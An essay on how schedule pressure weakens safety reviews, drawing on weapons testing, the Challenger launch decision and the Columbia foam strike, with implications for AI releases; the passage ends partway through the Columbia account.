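# Schedule pressure and safety review in aviation, pharmaceuticals and spaceflight, and what it implies for AI releases

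## How a deadline shortens a safety review

A safety review is the set of tests, analyses and meetings that must end in approval before a product flies, goes on sale or reaches its users. Schedule pressure is the pressure on the people who build, test or approve the product to meet a date. It may come from a competitor, a customer, a budget or a law. The two conflict when an organisation promises a date before it knows what the review will find, as happens in most large projects. Investigators have publicly examined the consequences for the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, Boeing's Starliner capsule and its 737 MAX airliner, and researchers have studied the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deadlines for reviewing new drugs. Companies that develop AI models now face similar release decisions, with strong competitors and a much shorter record to learn from.

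### Builders, reviewers and deciders

A release decision involves three roles. Builders design and make the product, and are usually responsible for the schedule. Reviewers test it and look for reasons it may not be ready. Deciders hear from both and choose whether to release it. In a small firm one person may fill all three roles, while in a large programme they are split between departments or employers. Separating the roles does little good unless a reviewer's finding can change the decision, and the decider is often responsible for meeting the release date as well as for safety.

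American weapons programmes are a well-documented example of conflict between managers and testers. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, compared these programmes with leading commercial firms in *A More Constructive Test Approach Is Key to Better Weapon System Outcomes* (2000). A weapons programme had to win funding in every budget cycle, and a failed test could lose it that funding. Managers therefore had reason to postpone difficult tests and keep the results to themselves. As long as no valid test result existed, a programme's sponsors could keep asserting the performance they had projected. Testers mostly worked at a distance from the design effort, joined the planning late, and were overruled when they objected. Testers were not always right, though. One programme manager told GAO that testers had insisted on testing against requirements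 the customer had already abandoned, because the regulations backed them.

### Why testing pays for earlier delays

Nobody can test a complete system before it exists, so the most realistic tests come last. If design work runs late and the end date is fixed, the delay cuts into the remaining work, which is mostly testing.

The classic account for software is Frederick Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Testing time depends on how many errors there are and how subtle they are, and planners tend to expect few. Brooks's rule of thumb gave half of a schedule to testing. Few of the conventionally scheduled projects he examined had planned for that much, but most ended up spending it, and many were on schedule until system testing. Delays therefore become apparent close to the delivery date, when the project is fully staffed, daily costs are highest, and other people have made plans around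 the product. Hiring more staff then helps little, because the people who are behind have to train them. A manager can openly cut the task or move the date. Otherwise, Brooks wrote, the task will be "silently trimmed by hasty design and incomplete testing".

The same mechanism operates outside software, and the last stage can be something other than a test. In 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described shuttle flight preparation as a chain in which each group relied on the previous group's output. Extra money and staff could absorb an early change of plan but not a late one, and the effect of a late change passed down to the end of the chain, which for flight design and software was crew training. Each group believed it had enough time for its own job, but forecasts in January 1986 showed that future crews would have significantly less training time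 than NASA wanted.

Plans often allow too little time and money for testing from the start. On the weapons programmes it reviewed, GAO found that these were "more a by-product than a centerpiece" of the estimates. The planners of the F-22 fighter assumed a software error rate of 15%, although the C-17 transport had shown 60% and the B-2 bomber 100%. *Effectiveness of DOD Development Test and Evaluation*, a 1979 GAO report, covered six programmes with rising costs and slipping schedules. In five of them, the responsible agencies reduced or skipped tests planned to settle technical doubts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) still describes programmes that start with optimistic assumptions about test results, then lose time and money when the results are worse.

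### What 25 lost days can cost

Suppose a company plans 60 days of testing before a fixed release date. Design work runs 25 days late, which leaves 35 days for testing. The product has a dangerous fault that appears on average once in 20 test days.

If the fault is equally likely to appear on any test day, regardless of what happened on earlier days, the probability that *T* days pass without a sign of it is exp(−*T*/20). That is about 5% for the full 60 days and about 17% for the shortened 35 days. Cutting testing time by 42% therefore makes the company about three and a half times as likely to release the product with the fault undetected.

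The result depends heavily on how often the fault shows itself:

| Average interval between appearances | Chance of missing it in 60 days | Chance of missing it in 35 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 test days | under 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 20 test days | 5% | 17% |
| 50 test days | 30% | 50% |
| 200 test days | 74% | 84% |

In either period, testers will catch a frequent fault and will probably miss a very rare one. The lost days matter most for faults that fall between these two. The shortened test still catches the 20-day fault about five times in six, so a team that cuts its testing will usually find that the shortcut did no harm.

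Both assumptions behind the formula can fail. The rate of discovery is rarely constant. Testers will find fewer faults in the last 25 days than the formula implies if they run the most revealing tests first, and more if they save the most realistic tests for the end, which is common. There is also almost no time to repair a fault found on day 34 of 35.

The more dangerous assumption is that the tests can reveal the fault at all. If they cannot, 60 days of testing are no better than 35. The US Navy's SLAM-ER missile went through more than 3,490 hardware tests of its parts and over 1,800 software simulations. But GAO found that the programme had left known problems of the missile's predecessor out of its plan, and that developers had set up some flight tests to succeed. The ground crew once warmed the target area to help the heat-sensing seeker. When the Navy's own crews fired the missile under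 realistic conditions, 5 of 11 firings succeeded.

### Five routes from the date to the decision

Schedule pressure can also weaken a review that keeps all its days. Together with the plain loss of tests, the cases show five routes:

- Deciders reverse the burden of proof, so that those who want to wait must show that the product is unsafe, as happened on the eve of Challenger's last launch.
- Managers reclassify a warning as a routine matter, as NASA did with the foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank in the years before the loss of Columbia.
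- Builders split a long test into shorter pieces or drop it, as Boeing did before Starliner's first test flight in 2019.
- A regulator moves much of the review inside the manufacturer, as the Federal Aviation Administration did with the 737 MAX.
- A law or an agreement puts the reviewer on a clock, as with the goal dates for the FDA's decisions on new drugs.

Legislators and regulators adopted the last two arrangements openly, and partly for reasons other than speed. An organization may reverse the burden of proof or reclassify a warning without anyone announcing a decision, sometimes over years. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process normalization of deviance.

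### What would show that pressure did the harm

Nearly every project has a deadline, so it is easy to find one behind a disaster. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019), a systematic review of 102 papers, cites an investigation of failed software projects in which the delivery date had affected the development process in 93% of cases. That figure means little without the same figure for projects that succeeded. The review left out papers that brought in time pressure only afterwards, to explain an unexpected result.

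Better evidence would include records from before the failure showing that someone changed the review to keep the date, and would show that the missing work could have caught the fault that caused the failure. The THAAD programme, an Army project to build a missile that destroys other missiles, nearly meets both conditions. To put the weapon into service by an early date, managers dropped ground tests and component tests over the objections of the test staff. The seeker, which finds and tracks the target, was among the components that went into flight tests without a ground test and later contributed to failures. GAO traced several of the failed flights to problems that ground testing could have found. After eight failures in a row the programme was nearly cancelled, and development took eight years instead of four.

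Even a record this good leaves some doubt about the cause of any single failure. In the invented example, 17 in 100 shortened tests miss the fault, but 5 of those 17 would have missed it even with the full 60 days. An investigator who knew these numbers, which real investigators do not, could attribute about 70% of such failures to the lost days but could not say which ones.

It is also hard to tell how far time pressure itself causes faults. According to a review by Kuutila and colleagues, time pressure in software usually begins with an underestimate of the work. A project that is harder than its planners thought will tend to run late and contain more faults, whether or not anybody hurries. Faults also cause delays, because software full of defects gets held up in testing. Most of the stronger studies in the review do find that people under time pressure produce more work of lower quality.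 But some results conflict, and experience seems to matter. In one accounting study, professionals did better under pressure while students did worse.

The most useful evidence would compare hurried and unhurried projects, including those that succeeded. Spaceflight allows such a comparison because a mission to another planet must leave when the planets line up, while most satellites can wait. The Aerospace Corporation (2008), a research organisation that advises the US government on space programmes, compared 10 planetary missions with 56 that stayed in Earth orbit. The planetary schedules grew by 3.9% on average and the others by 38.3%. But only 30% of the planetary missions succeeded fully, against 84% of the others, and 30% failed catastrophically, against 9%. Chance alone is unlikely to produce so wide a gap, even with only ten planetary missions. However, planetary missions are also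 harder, because a spacecraft that has to cruise for months and then land on Mars can fail in ways that a weather satellite cannot. The fixed launch date may therefore explain much or little of the difference.

Other comparisons of this kind have proved shaky. *Exploring the Limits of "Faster, Better, Cheaper" With Mission Cost Risk Assessment* (Smart, Fryer and Born, 2001) reported that a 2000 Aerospace Corporation study, which was highly critical of NASA's quick and cheap missions, did not match the experience of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Before the two Mars Exploration Rovers landed, The Space Review noted that they sat in "a sea of red dots of failure" on the corporation's chart of schedule against complexity. Both landed safely in January 2004 and worked for years. The corporation's analyst had thought the project very fast but adequately funded, so money may make up for some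 haste.

People tend to judge tight schedules by their latest outcome. *Faster-Better-Cheaper Projects* (Dillon and Madsen, 2015) describes how NASA's policy of small, low-cost spacecraft looked like a success while its early missions met their goals, and like a failed experiment after two Mars spacecraft were lost in 1999. Studies of good practice have a similar weakness. GAO picked firms known for good results, and found some that worked to tight dates and tested more: DuPont cut its development time by 40 to 60% while putting greater weight on testing, and Boeing reduced changes, errors and rework on its 777-200 airliner by more than 60%. These are real counterexamples to the idea that a deadline must damage a review, but Boeing's later record shows that one good programme is not a reliable guide to the company that ran it.

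Accident cases have the opposite bias. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) draw on Challenger, the 737 MAX and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. They say that they chose cases with thorough records, and that such cases show how the dynamics operate, "not how often they end in failure". They add that the full record exists only after the failure. When an organisation hurries its review and no accident follows, no commission of inquiry publishes its memos.

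An inquiry into one failure sometimes also examines a rushed project that had not failed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident also looked at the Centaur, a rocket stage with highly volatile fuel that two shuttles were to carry into orbit in May 1986. Missing the planetary launch window would have meant waiting a year. About three months before the launches, the last of four safety reviews was falling behind schedule, several safety waivers were still pending, and NASA had not approved the safety improvements planned for a military version for use on these two rockets. After Challenger broke up, NASA set aside more than $75 million to make those improvements. The two missions might have flown without trouble even without them, and then few people outside NASA would have had a reason to read the reviews.

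## The Challenger launch decision

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in the right booster rocket. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch because they doubted the joint would seal in the cold. Their managers overruled them the same night. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, took testimony from almost everyone involved, so the decision can be followed nearly hour by hour.

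### The joint and its seals

Each booster was a stack of four steel cases packed with solid fuel. At each joint between cases, which engineers called a "field joint", a tongue on the upper case (the tang) slotted into a U-shaped rim on the lower one (the clevis). Two rubber O-rings ran around the joint, behind a layer of putty, to keep the burning gas inside. Thiokol expected the pressure at ignition to push the primary ring into the gap between the steel parts and seal it within a fraction of a second. If that ring failed, the secondary ring was meant to take over. The nozzle joint had similar rings.

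When NASA chose a contractor in 1973, its evaluators ranked Thiokol last of four bidders on design and development. Thiokol won mainly on cost, and the selection officials considered its technical weaknesses easy to correct.

In 1977, Thiokol pumped water into a case at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. Its engineers had calculated that pressure would close the joint. Instead, the tang and clevis bent apart by as much as 0.052 inches, which loosened the rings just when they needed to seal. Thiokol did not expect this to cause significant problems, but Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". Ray then drafted two memos, in 1978 and 1979, which his branch chief signed. One warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". The Commission found no reply to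 either memo.

All this happened before the shuttle first flew in 1981, so the later rush to launch did not create the fault and could only have affected how people responded to it.

On the second mission, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring, the worst damage ever found on a primary ring in a field joint of a recovered booster. Nobody reported it at the top-level readiness review for the next flight. A year later, after more tests, Marshall's managers accepted that the secondary ring stopped working once the joint had opened. They reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", NASA's term for a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle. But no manager proposed to redesign the joint or stop flying. As the damage recurred, NASA and Thiokol raised how much they considered acceptable.

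They had some grounds for this. A NASA chart in the hearing record showed erosion of the primary ring in only 6 of 171 field joints, and the primary ring had sealed in every field joint that engineers examined.

The warnings became more serious in 1985. In January, flight 51-C took off with its rings at 53°F, the coldest so far. Engineers later found coal-black grease between the rings, a sign that gas had blown past the primary ring before it sealed. On another flight that year, the primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed at all, and gas eroded the secondary ring. In July, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his management in the memo *SRM O-Ring Erosion/Potential Failure Criticality* that if this happened in a field joint, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held. The same month, Marshall placed a launch constraint on the boosters, which formally barred flights until the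 problem was addressed. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, waived it for six flights in a row.

### Twenty-four flights a year

NASA had promised Congress and its customers that the shuttle would make space travel routine and cheap, and it could be cheap only if the shuttle flew often. One early plan called for a mission every week. In 1985, NASA flew nine missions and projected 24 a year by 1990. The Commission found that even nine had strained the system, and it doubted that NASA could have managed the 15 planned for 1986.

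Spare parts ran short first. By the spring of 1986 NASA should have had 50,000 items in stock to support 12 flights a year, but suppliers had delivered only 32,000. Budget cuts had removed $83.3 million of the $285.3 million requested for orbiter logistics. To keep flying, technicians moved parts from one shuttle to another. They did this for 45 of the roughly 300 parts that Challenger needed before its last flight, and each swap risked damaging something.

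Crew training also limited the number of flights, since NASA's two simulators could train crews for at most 12 to 15 a year. At Kennedy Space Center in Florida, where the shuttles took off, many contract employees worked 72 hours a week or more. Investigators partly blamed fatigue and shift work for a serious loss of liquid oxygen on 6 January 1986, less than five minutes before another shuttle's planned lift-off.

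Managers also had less attention to give each flight. Harold Draughon, who managed mission integration at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston, said he spent more than half his time on unimportant payloads, such as chicken eggs, because customers added them so late.

The flight rate affected the review of the O-rings in at least one way. NASA held Challenger's readiness review on 15 January, while the previous mission, 61-C, was still in orbit. Four days after the review, inspectors finished examining that mission's boosters and found erosion in a field joint and further ring damage in both nozzle joints. A slower schedule would have given the reviewers these findings. They might not have changed their minds, though, given how Marshall had handled earlier erosion.

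There was also a rumor that the White House wanted Challenger in orbit for the President's State of the Union address. The Commission questioned everyone who would have arranged a broadcast and found no plan for one. Everyone with a key role in the launch decision swore that no outsider had pressed them to launch. So the evidence for schedule pressure concerns the programme as a whole, and nobody has produced an order to launch that morning.

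### The evening of 27 January 1986

High crosswinds stopped a launch attempt on 27 January. NASA's managers asked whether anyone objected to trying again at 9:38 the next morning, and nobody did. But the forecast was for a low of about 22°F overnight and 26°F at launch. At Thiokol's plant in Utah, Robert Ebeling heard the forecast and called the engineers together. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, told Ebeling to involve Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering. McDonald wanted the engineers rather than the programme's managers to decide on a safe temperature.

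On a first call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol's staff suggested delaying the launch until at least noon. Judson Lovingood of Marshall understood this as a recommendation to delay. He urged his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme from Houston. Reinartz thought the staff had only raised questions that needed looking into, and he did not call Aldrich.

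The main teleconference between Utah, Marshall and Kennedy began at 8:45 p.m. Thiokol's engineers had faxed their charts, some of them handwritten. Boisjoly explained that cold rubber hardens, so sealing the gap would be like pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. The primary ring would therefore take longer to seal. The secondary ring could catch a leak during roughly the first 0.17 seconds after ignition, but after that the joint would have begun to open and the backup would be doubtful. He also pointed out that the coldest flight, 51-C, had the worst soot.

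Someone on the line objected that gas had also blown past an O-ring on flight 61-A, at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that far more gas had blown past on 51-C. When asked to quantify the danger, he said he could not. He and his colleague Arnold Thompson had been trying since October to get data on how quickly cold O-rings spring back.

Lund then presented Thiokol's written recommendation not to launch until the rings reached 53°F. Mulloy asked Joseph Kilminster, Thiokol's booster manager, for his view, and Kilminster supported the engineers.

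NASA's managers did not accept Thiokol's reasoning. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by it, though he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the case for flying. NASA had no launch rule about joint temperature, and he thought Thiokol was inventing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He said such a rule might ground the shuttle until April. He later said he could not remember exactly when he made that remark, and believed only the people with him at Kennedy had heard it.

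McDonald could see why NASA questioned the 53°F limit, which was simply the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. But he understood that Thiokol had qualified the motor only down to 40°F, and he could not see how anyone could accept a launch below that. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel. McDonald thought this absurd, since such a large mass of fuel would stay warm through a cold night while the O-rings around it froze.

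At about 10:30, Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately. Thiokol's line stayed on mute for half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Test results favoured launching, since rings had sealed even with cuts 0.125 inches deep. The managers counted this as three times the worst erosion, although it was only about 2.4 times the 0.053 inches recorded in 1981. Thompson walked up to the managers and sketched the joint for them again. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they weren't persuading the managers. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four managers present made the decision without polling the engineers.

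When Thiokol came back on the line at about 11 p.m., Kilminster read out its new position, which was that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and that Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed and faxed it.

### Who had to prove what

Lund later told the Commission that his company had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he did not notice the change until days later. Boisjoly described the same reversal of the burden of proof. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, asked him whether he had been looking for proof that the seal would fail, and he said yes. Feynman replied that Boisjoly could not have found it, because five of the six field joints held the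 next day.

Hardy remembered the evening differently. He thought the discussion was much like those on many earlier readiness issues, and that anyone could have spoken. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. Lund and Boisjoly also testified after the accident, when both had reason to defend their own conduct. But a separate dispute the next morning supports their account. Ice had covered the launch tower, and Rockwell, which built the orbiter, did not know where the ice would fly at ignition. Rockwell's vice president at Kennedy told NASA that the company could not assure that it was safe to fly. NASA's managers noted that he had not insisted on a delay, and went ahead. The Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous and ruled out the ice as a cause of the accident, but it criticised NASA for appearing to make a contractor prove that a launch was unsafe.

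### What never reached the top

Shuttle launches needed approval at four levels. The contractors first certified their hardware in writing. Project managers at the NASA centres reviewed it next, then Aldrich, and finally Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters. For Challenger, this process produced several inches of paper, none of which mentioned the O-ring problems. Moore and Aldrich did not know about the launch constraint or Mulloy's six waivers. Aldrich later discovered that the booster project did not count O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so he had received no anomaly reports about it from flight to flight.

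At about 11:30 p.m. on 27 January, Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich. They discussed the rough seas facing the booster recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy later explained that nobody had broken a launch rule, so the matter belonged at his level of management, which had resolved it. Aldrich and Moore testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections, as did the launch director and the director of Kennedy.

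The Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that these officials would have launched had they known all the facts. The officials said the same, but only after the accident had killed seven people. The conduct of William Lucas, Marshall's director, leaves more room for doubt. At 5 a.m. he learned that some people at Thiokol had at first opposed launching below 53°F, and he saw the signed fax that reversed their advice. He raised no objection and told neither Moore nor Aldrich. He testified that he would have objected had he known that nearly all the engineers were against launching. Learning of the earlier objection was not enough to make him object, because he also believed the engineers had withdrawn it.

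### What the flight record could show

Everyone on the call knew of the damage at 75°F, and it made the link to cold look weak. Cherry's *Challenger* reprints two plots from a 1989 paper by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley on the launch decision. One shows only the seven flights with heat damage to field-joint rings. Flight 51-C, at 53°F, had three incidents and 61-A, at 75°F, had two. The other five had one each, at temperatures in between. The points form a rough U, with no obvious trend.

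The other plot adds the 16 flights without damage, which people had left out because they thought these contained no information about temperature:

| Ring temperature | Flights | Flights with damage | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 | 4 |

All four of the coldest flights had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest of the 23 is 7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20, or about 0.4%. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the line between cold and warm was drawn after seeing the results. A regression avoids that problem by using every flight's temperature. In a teaching example with the same kind of data, Simonoff (1999) found that the odds of damage to a ring fell by about 11% with each additional degree.

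On that slope, the odds at 31°F, the launch temperature the statisticians used, are nearly 13 times the odds at 53°F. But no shuttle had flown within 22 degrees of 31°F, so the slope may not continue that far. In an exercise based on the 1989 paper, Jackson estimated the chance of damage to a single ring at 36°F, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.6% to 97.4%.

For a damaged ring to destroy the shuttle, gas has to get past the primary ring and the secondary ring has to fail as well. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated that the probability of this sequence was at least 13% at 31°F, and would have been at least 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. When they allowed for uncertainty in their inputs, the average estimate for 31°F rose to at least 16%. The estimates for the last steps are the least certain, because no field joint had ever had an eroded secondary ring. The 13% figure suggests that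 the risk was far too high for a crewed launch, but it is not a measurement of that risk.

The estimate also shows why the burden of proof mattered so much. At a 13% risk, the shuttle would probably survive, so engineers could not prove that it would fail. Managers could not have proved that the launch was safe either, so whichever side had to prove its case with the evidence available that night was going to lose.

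NASA rarely made such calculations. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything." Feynman criticized this attitude in an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, "Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle". He found that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman's own estimate was about 1 in 100, according to Big Think.

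Twenty-four successful flights could not settle the question, since a run that long has a 79% probability if the risk per flight is 1%, and a 29% probability even if the risk is 5%. Feynman also rejected the argument that erosion only a third of the way to failure gave the rings a safety factor of three. The designers had not intended the rings to erode at all. In his view, erosion showed that something was wrong, and nobody understood it well enough to predict how deep it would go next time.

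### Three explanations and their remedies

The Commission mostly blamed poor communication. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, it found that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and failed to tell senior officials or act promptly. The Commission also concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". If this is right, NASA needed rules requiring waivers and objections to be reported to the people who approve a launch, and a way for engineers to reach those people directly. The Commission also recommended a flight rate that matched NASA's resources.

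In its own 1986 inquiry, the House Committee on Science and Technology agreed about the joint but doubted that communication was the underlying problem. It concluded that information about the joint had been available at all levels of shuttle management, and that NASA and Thiokol had made poor technical decisions for years. Aldrich's testimony partly supports this. He complained that Marshall and headquarters had reviewed the joint together in the summer of 1985 without going through his office, so at least some people at headquarters knew of the trouble. The committee also found that Congress and the White House had helped create the pressure to fly more often. President Reagan's 1982 space policy had made the programme's first priority becoming fully operational and cost-effective. On this account, better reporting would have done little good while NASA's funders still expected more flights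 than the agency could safely make. They would have had to accept fewer flights or pay for more parts, people and testing.

Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She had expected to find that managers broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. After years in the archives, she concluded that they had mostly followed the rules and believed the launch was safe. She called the process that led to this the normalization of deviance. Engineers found damage that departed from the design standard, analysed it, and decided that the risk was acceptable. The next flight came back safely, which seemed to confirm their judgment, so they accepted similar damage more readily and went on to analyse slightly worse damage in the same way. Each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before. Vaughan accepted that NASA was under pressure to fly, but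 she argued that this pressure had become part of people's ordinary sense of good work, so they did not feel they were choosing between safety and the schedule.

Much of the testimony fits her account. Mulloy had formally granted his waivers, Hardy refused to overrule the contractor, and both asked for numbers because Marshall's engineers normally had to supply them. Other testimony fits less well. Lund and Boisjoly said that the burden of proof was reversed that evening, which is hard to reconcile with people following their normal practice. Aldrich also said that programme rules required critical problems to be reported up to him and to Moore. Vaughan's explanation is most convincing for the years in which erosion became acceptable, while the Commission's better explains the final night.

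If she is right, the problem is harder to fix. Replacing the managers would not help if their successors inherited the same record of accepted damage. A new reporting rule would not help either if the people who had to report saw nothing unusual. Someone outside the group that had grown used to the erosion would have had to re-examine it, with the authority to ask why a ring that should never burn had burned on seven flights.

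## Columbia and the Space Station assembly date

NASA resumed shuttle flights in September 1988 with redesigned boosters and completed 87 missions over the next 14 years. On 1 February 2003, Columbia broke up while returning from a 16-day research flight, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Foam had been coming off the tank since the first shuttle flight, and people at NASA had grown used to it, much as they had to burnt O-rings. But this time managers were also working towards a specific date, so it is easier to trace how the schedule affected their decisions.

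### Where 19 February 2004 came from

NASA planned to launch Node 2, the section that would complete the American core of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. By 2001 the Station was over budget and behind schedule. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA was on probation with the White House and Congress, and had to prove that it could keep to a budget and a timetable. A task force had recommended saving money by flying to the Station only four times a year, and planners arrived at the Node 2 date by rearranging the assembly sequence to fit. By all accounts the date was realistic at first, and managers assumed they could move it if they had good reason.

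The date soon became hard to move. NASA risked losing support for enlarging the Station further if it missed the date. Sean O'Keefe, who took over NASA in December 2001, had proposed the Station's management plan himself while working at the White House budget office. The shuttle and Station managers briefed him every month, and more than half of their slides typically dealt with the days of margin left before Node 2. Headquarters also sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the launch. Employees found it amusing because they did not think anyone could meet the date.

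### How NASA used up the margin

Before the Station, NASA could fly another mission first when one was late. But Station assembly flights had to go in a fixed order and fit around Russian spacecraft and a 180-day limit on each crew's stay. One worker said a one-week slip could grow into a couple of months.

In the summer of 2002, technical problems grounded the whole shuttle fleet. Discovery would be in maintenance for another 17 months, and Columbia had never been equipped to reach the Station, so Atlantis and Endeavour would have to alternate on five consecutive missions. Managers decided to convert Columbia as soon as it returned from its research flight, so it could fly to the Station eight months later.

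Meeting the date would take ten flights in less than 16 months, or about seven and a half a year. That was fewer than the nine of 1985, but the flights were bunched towards the end. After Columbia's mission, NASA planned seven launches between 1 March 2003 and 19 February 2004. The first three gaps between launches averaged 72 days and the last three averaged 47. Four launches were scheduled for the final five months, close to the pace of 1985, when NASA had four orbiters in service and no Station to assemble.

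Managers charted the schedule margin in days, which fell with each delay and rose with each countermeasure. They planned work over the winter holidays, hired a third shift, cut back some tests of Station hardware, and reduced the shuttle's structural inspections. Schedules normally included six spare days in case a shuttle landed in California and had to be carried back to Florida. Planners had already removed those days from the schedules for the next two Station flights.

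By December 2002 the Station programme had no schedule margin. Endeavour had no spare processing time before any of its three flights, including the one with Node 2. Shuttle managers thought each could run 15 days late, or 45 days in all. They told O'Keefe that Node 2 would most probably launch between 19 March and 19 April, but on the same slide they kept 19 February as the target, so they were adding risk for a date they did not expect to meet.

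### An "action" instead of an anomaly

The shuttle's design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the crew. Yet orbiters returned with an average of 143 divots in their heat-resistant tiles, which were so soft in places that a thumbnail could mark them. In 1988, debris from a booster knocked a tile off Atlantis. Its commander later said the heat of re-entry might have burned through the hull if a thick aluminium plate had not happened to lie under the missing tile. But the shuttles kept landing safely, and by the early 1990s managers mostly treated foam damage as something to repair between flights. The Board called this an example of Vaughan's normalization of deviance.

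Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam shaped by hand where a strut joined the tank to the orbiter. On 7 October 2002, 33 seconds into STS-112, a piece about 4 by 5 by 12 inches broke off this ramp. It missed the orbiter and gouged the insulation at the base of a booster.

The engineers who reviewed the launch photographs recommended classifying the loss as an "In-Flight Anomaly", which would have required NASA to resolve the problem before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. NASA had classified every earlier bipod loss it knew of this way. But the committee responsible for the decision, chaired by shuttle programme manager Ron Dittemore, gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a correction. The project's answer was due on 5 December, but the next flight, STS-113, was scheduled for 10 November. The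 due date later slipped until after Columbia's planned return, so NASA would fly twice before it had an answer.

At STS-113's readiness review on 31 October, tank project manager Jerry Smelser argued that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights and that the bipod ramp's design had not changed. The second claim was wrong. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the same area would not shed foam again. Its staff had counted both bipod ramps, although only the left one had ever shed foam. They had also left out three earlier losses and treated flights without usable pictures as flights without losses. The Board later found losses on seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, including two that NASA had missed. Excluding Columbia's own loss leaves six in 71, which implies about a 16% chance that the ramp would lose foam on at least one of the next two flights.

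The head of safety challenged the tank project's reasoning, and the meeting changed the description of the foam from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to an "accepted risk". The new description acknowledged a danger but did not require anyone to reduce it. The reviewers of Columbia's flight then left the October strike out of their documents. Programme rules required them to discuss anomalies, but not actions.

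Classifying the foam loss as an anomaly might not have delayed either flight. After the first known loss of bipod foam, in 1983, managers closed the anomaly once the tiles were repaired, without correcting the cause. In 1992 they closed another anomaly two days before a launch by calling the damage an accepted risk. After a different part of the tank shed foam in 1997, they left the anomaly open for nine more flights while engineers tested corrections. The classification would at least have put foam on the agenda for Columbia's review, and the Board thought managers might then have looked harder at the strike on its wing.

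### The requests for pictures

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. The next day, photo analysts saw in launch footage that a large piece of debris had hit the left wing, but no camera had caught the damage clearly. Their chairman, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy, to see whether the military could photograph the wing in orbit.

Engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team to estimate the damage. They used a formula called Crater, which engineers had checked only against debris of up to 3 cubic inches, while the foam measured about 1,200. Crater predicted a gouge deeper than the tiles were thick, but the team discounted the result because the formula had overestimated damage in tests with small pieces. For the reinforced carbon panels on the wing's leading edge, the team used a similar formula based on ice. It predicted a hole if the debris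 struck at more than 15 degrees, and in one scenario the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. The team reasoned that foam, being less dense than ice, would not get through. The danger depended heavily on where the foam had hit, so the engineers wanted pictures.

On 21 January, they asked through two channels. Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, phoned Lambert Austin, who ran shuttle systems integration. Rodney Rocha, the team's co-chair, emailed his own engineering managers to ask whether they could "petition (beg) for outside agency assistance". Austin and Hale both contacted the Defense Department, and on the morning of 22 January the military began looking for suitable equipment. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes.

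Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, had asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and none did. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, and later said she had not known that its members wanted any. Notes obtained by the Board record her as saying that even if they saw something, they could not do anything about it. She was also concerned that turning Columbia to face the cameras would interrupt its experiments. Managers doubted that the pictures would be sharp enough, although nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know. Calvin Schomburg, a tile specialist they trusted but not an expert on the carbon panels, had told them that repairing any damage could wait until after landing.

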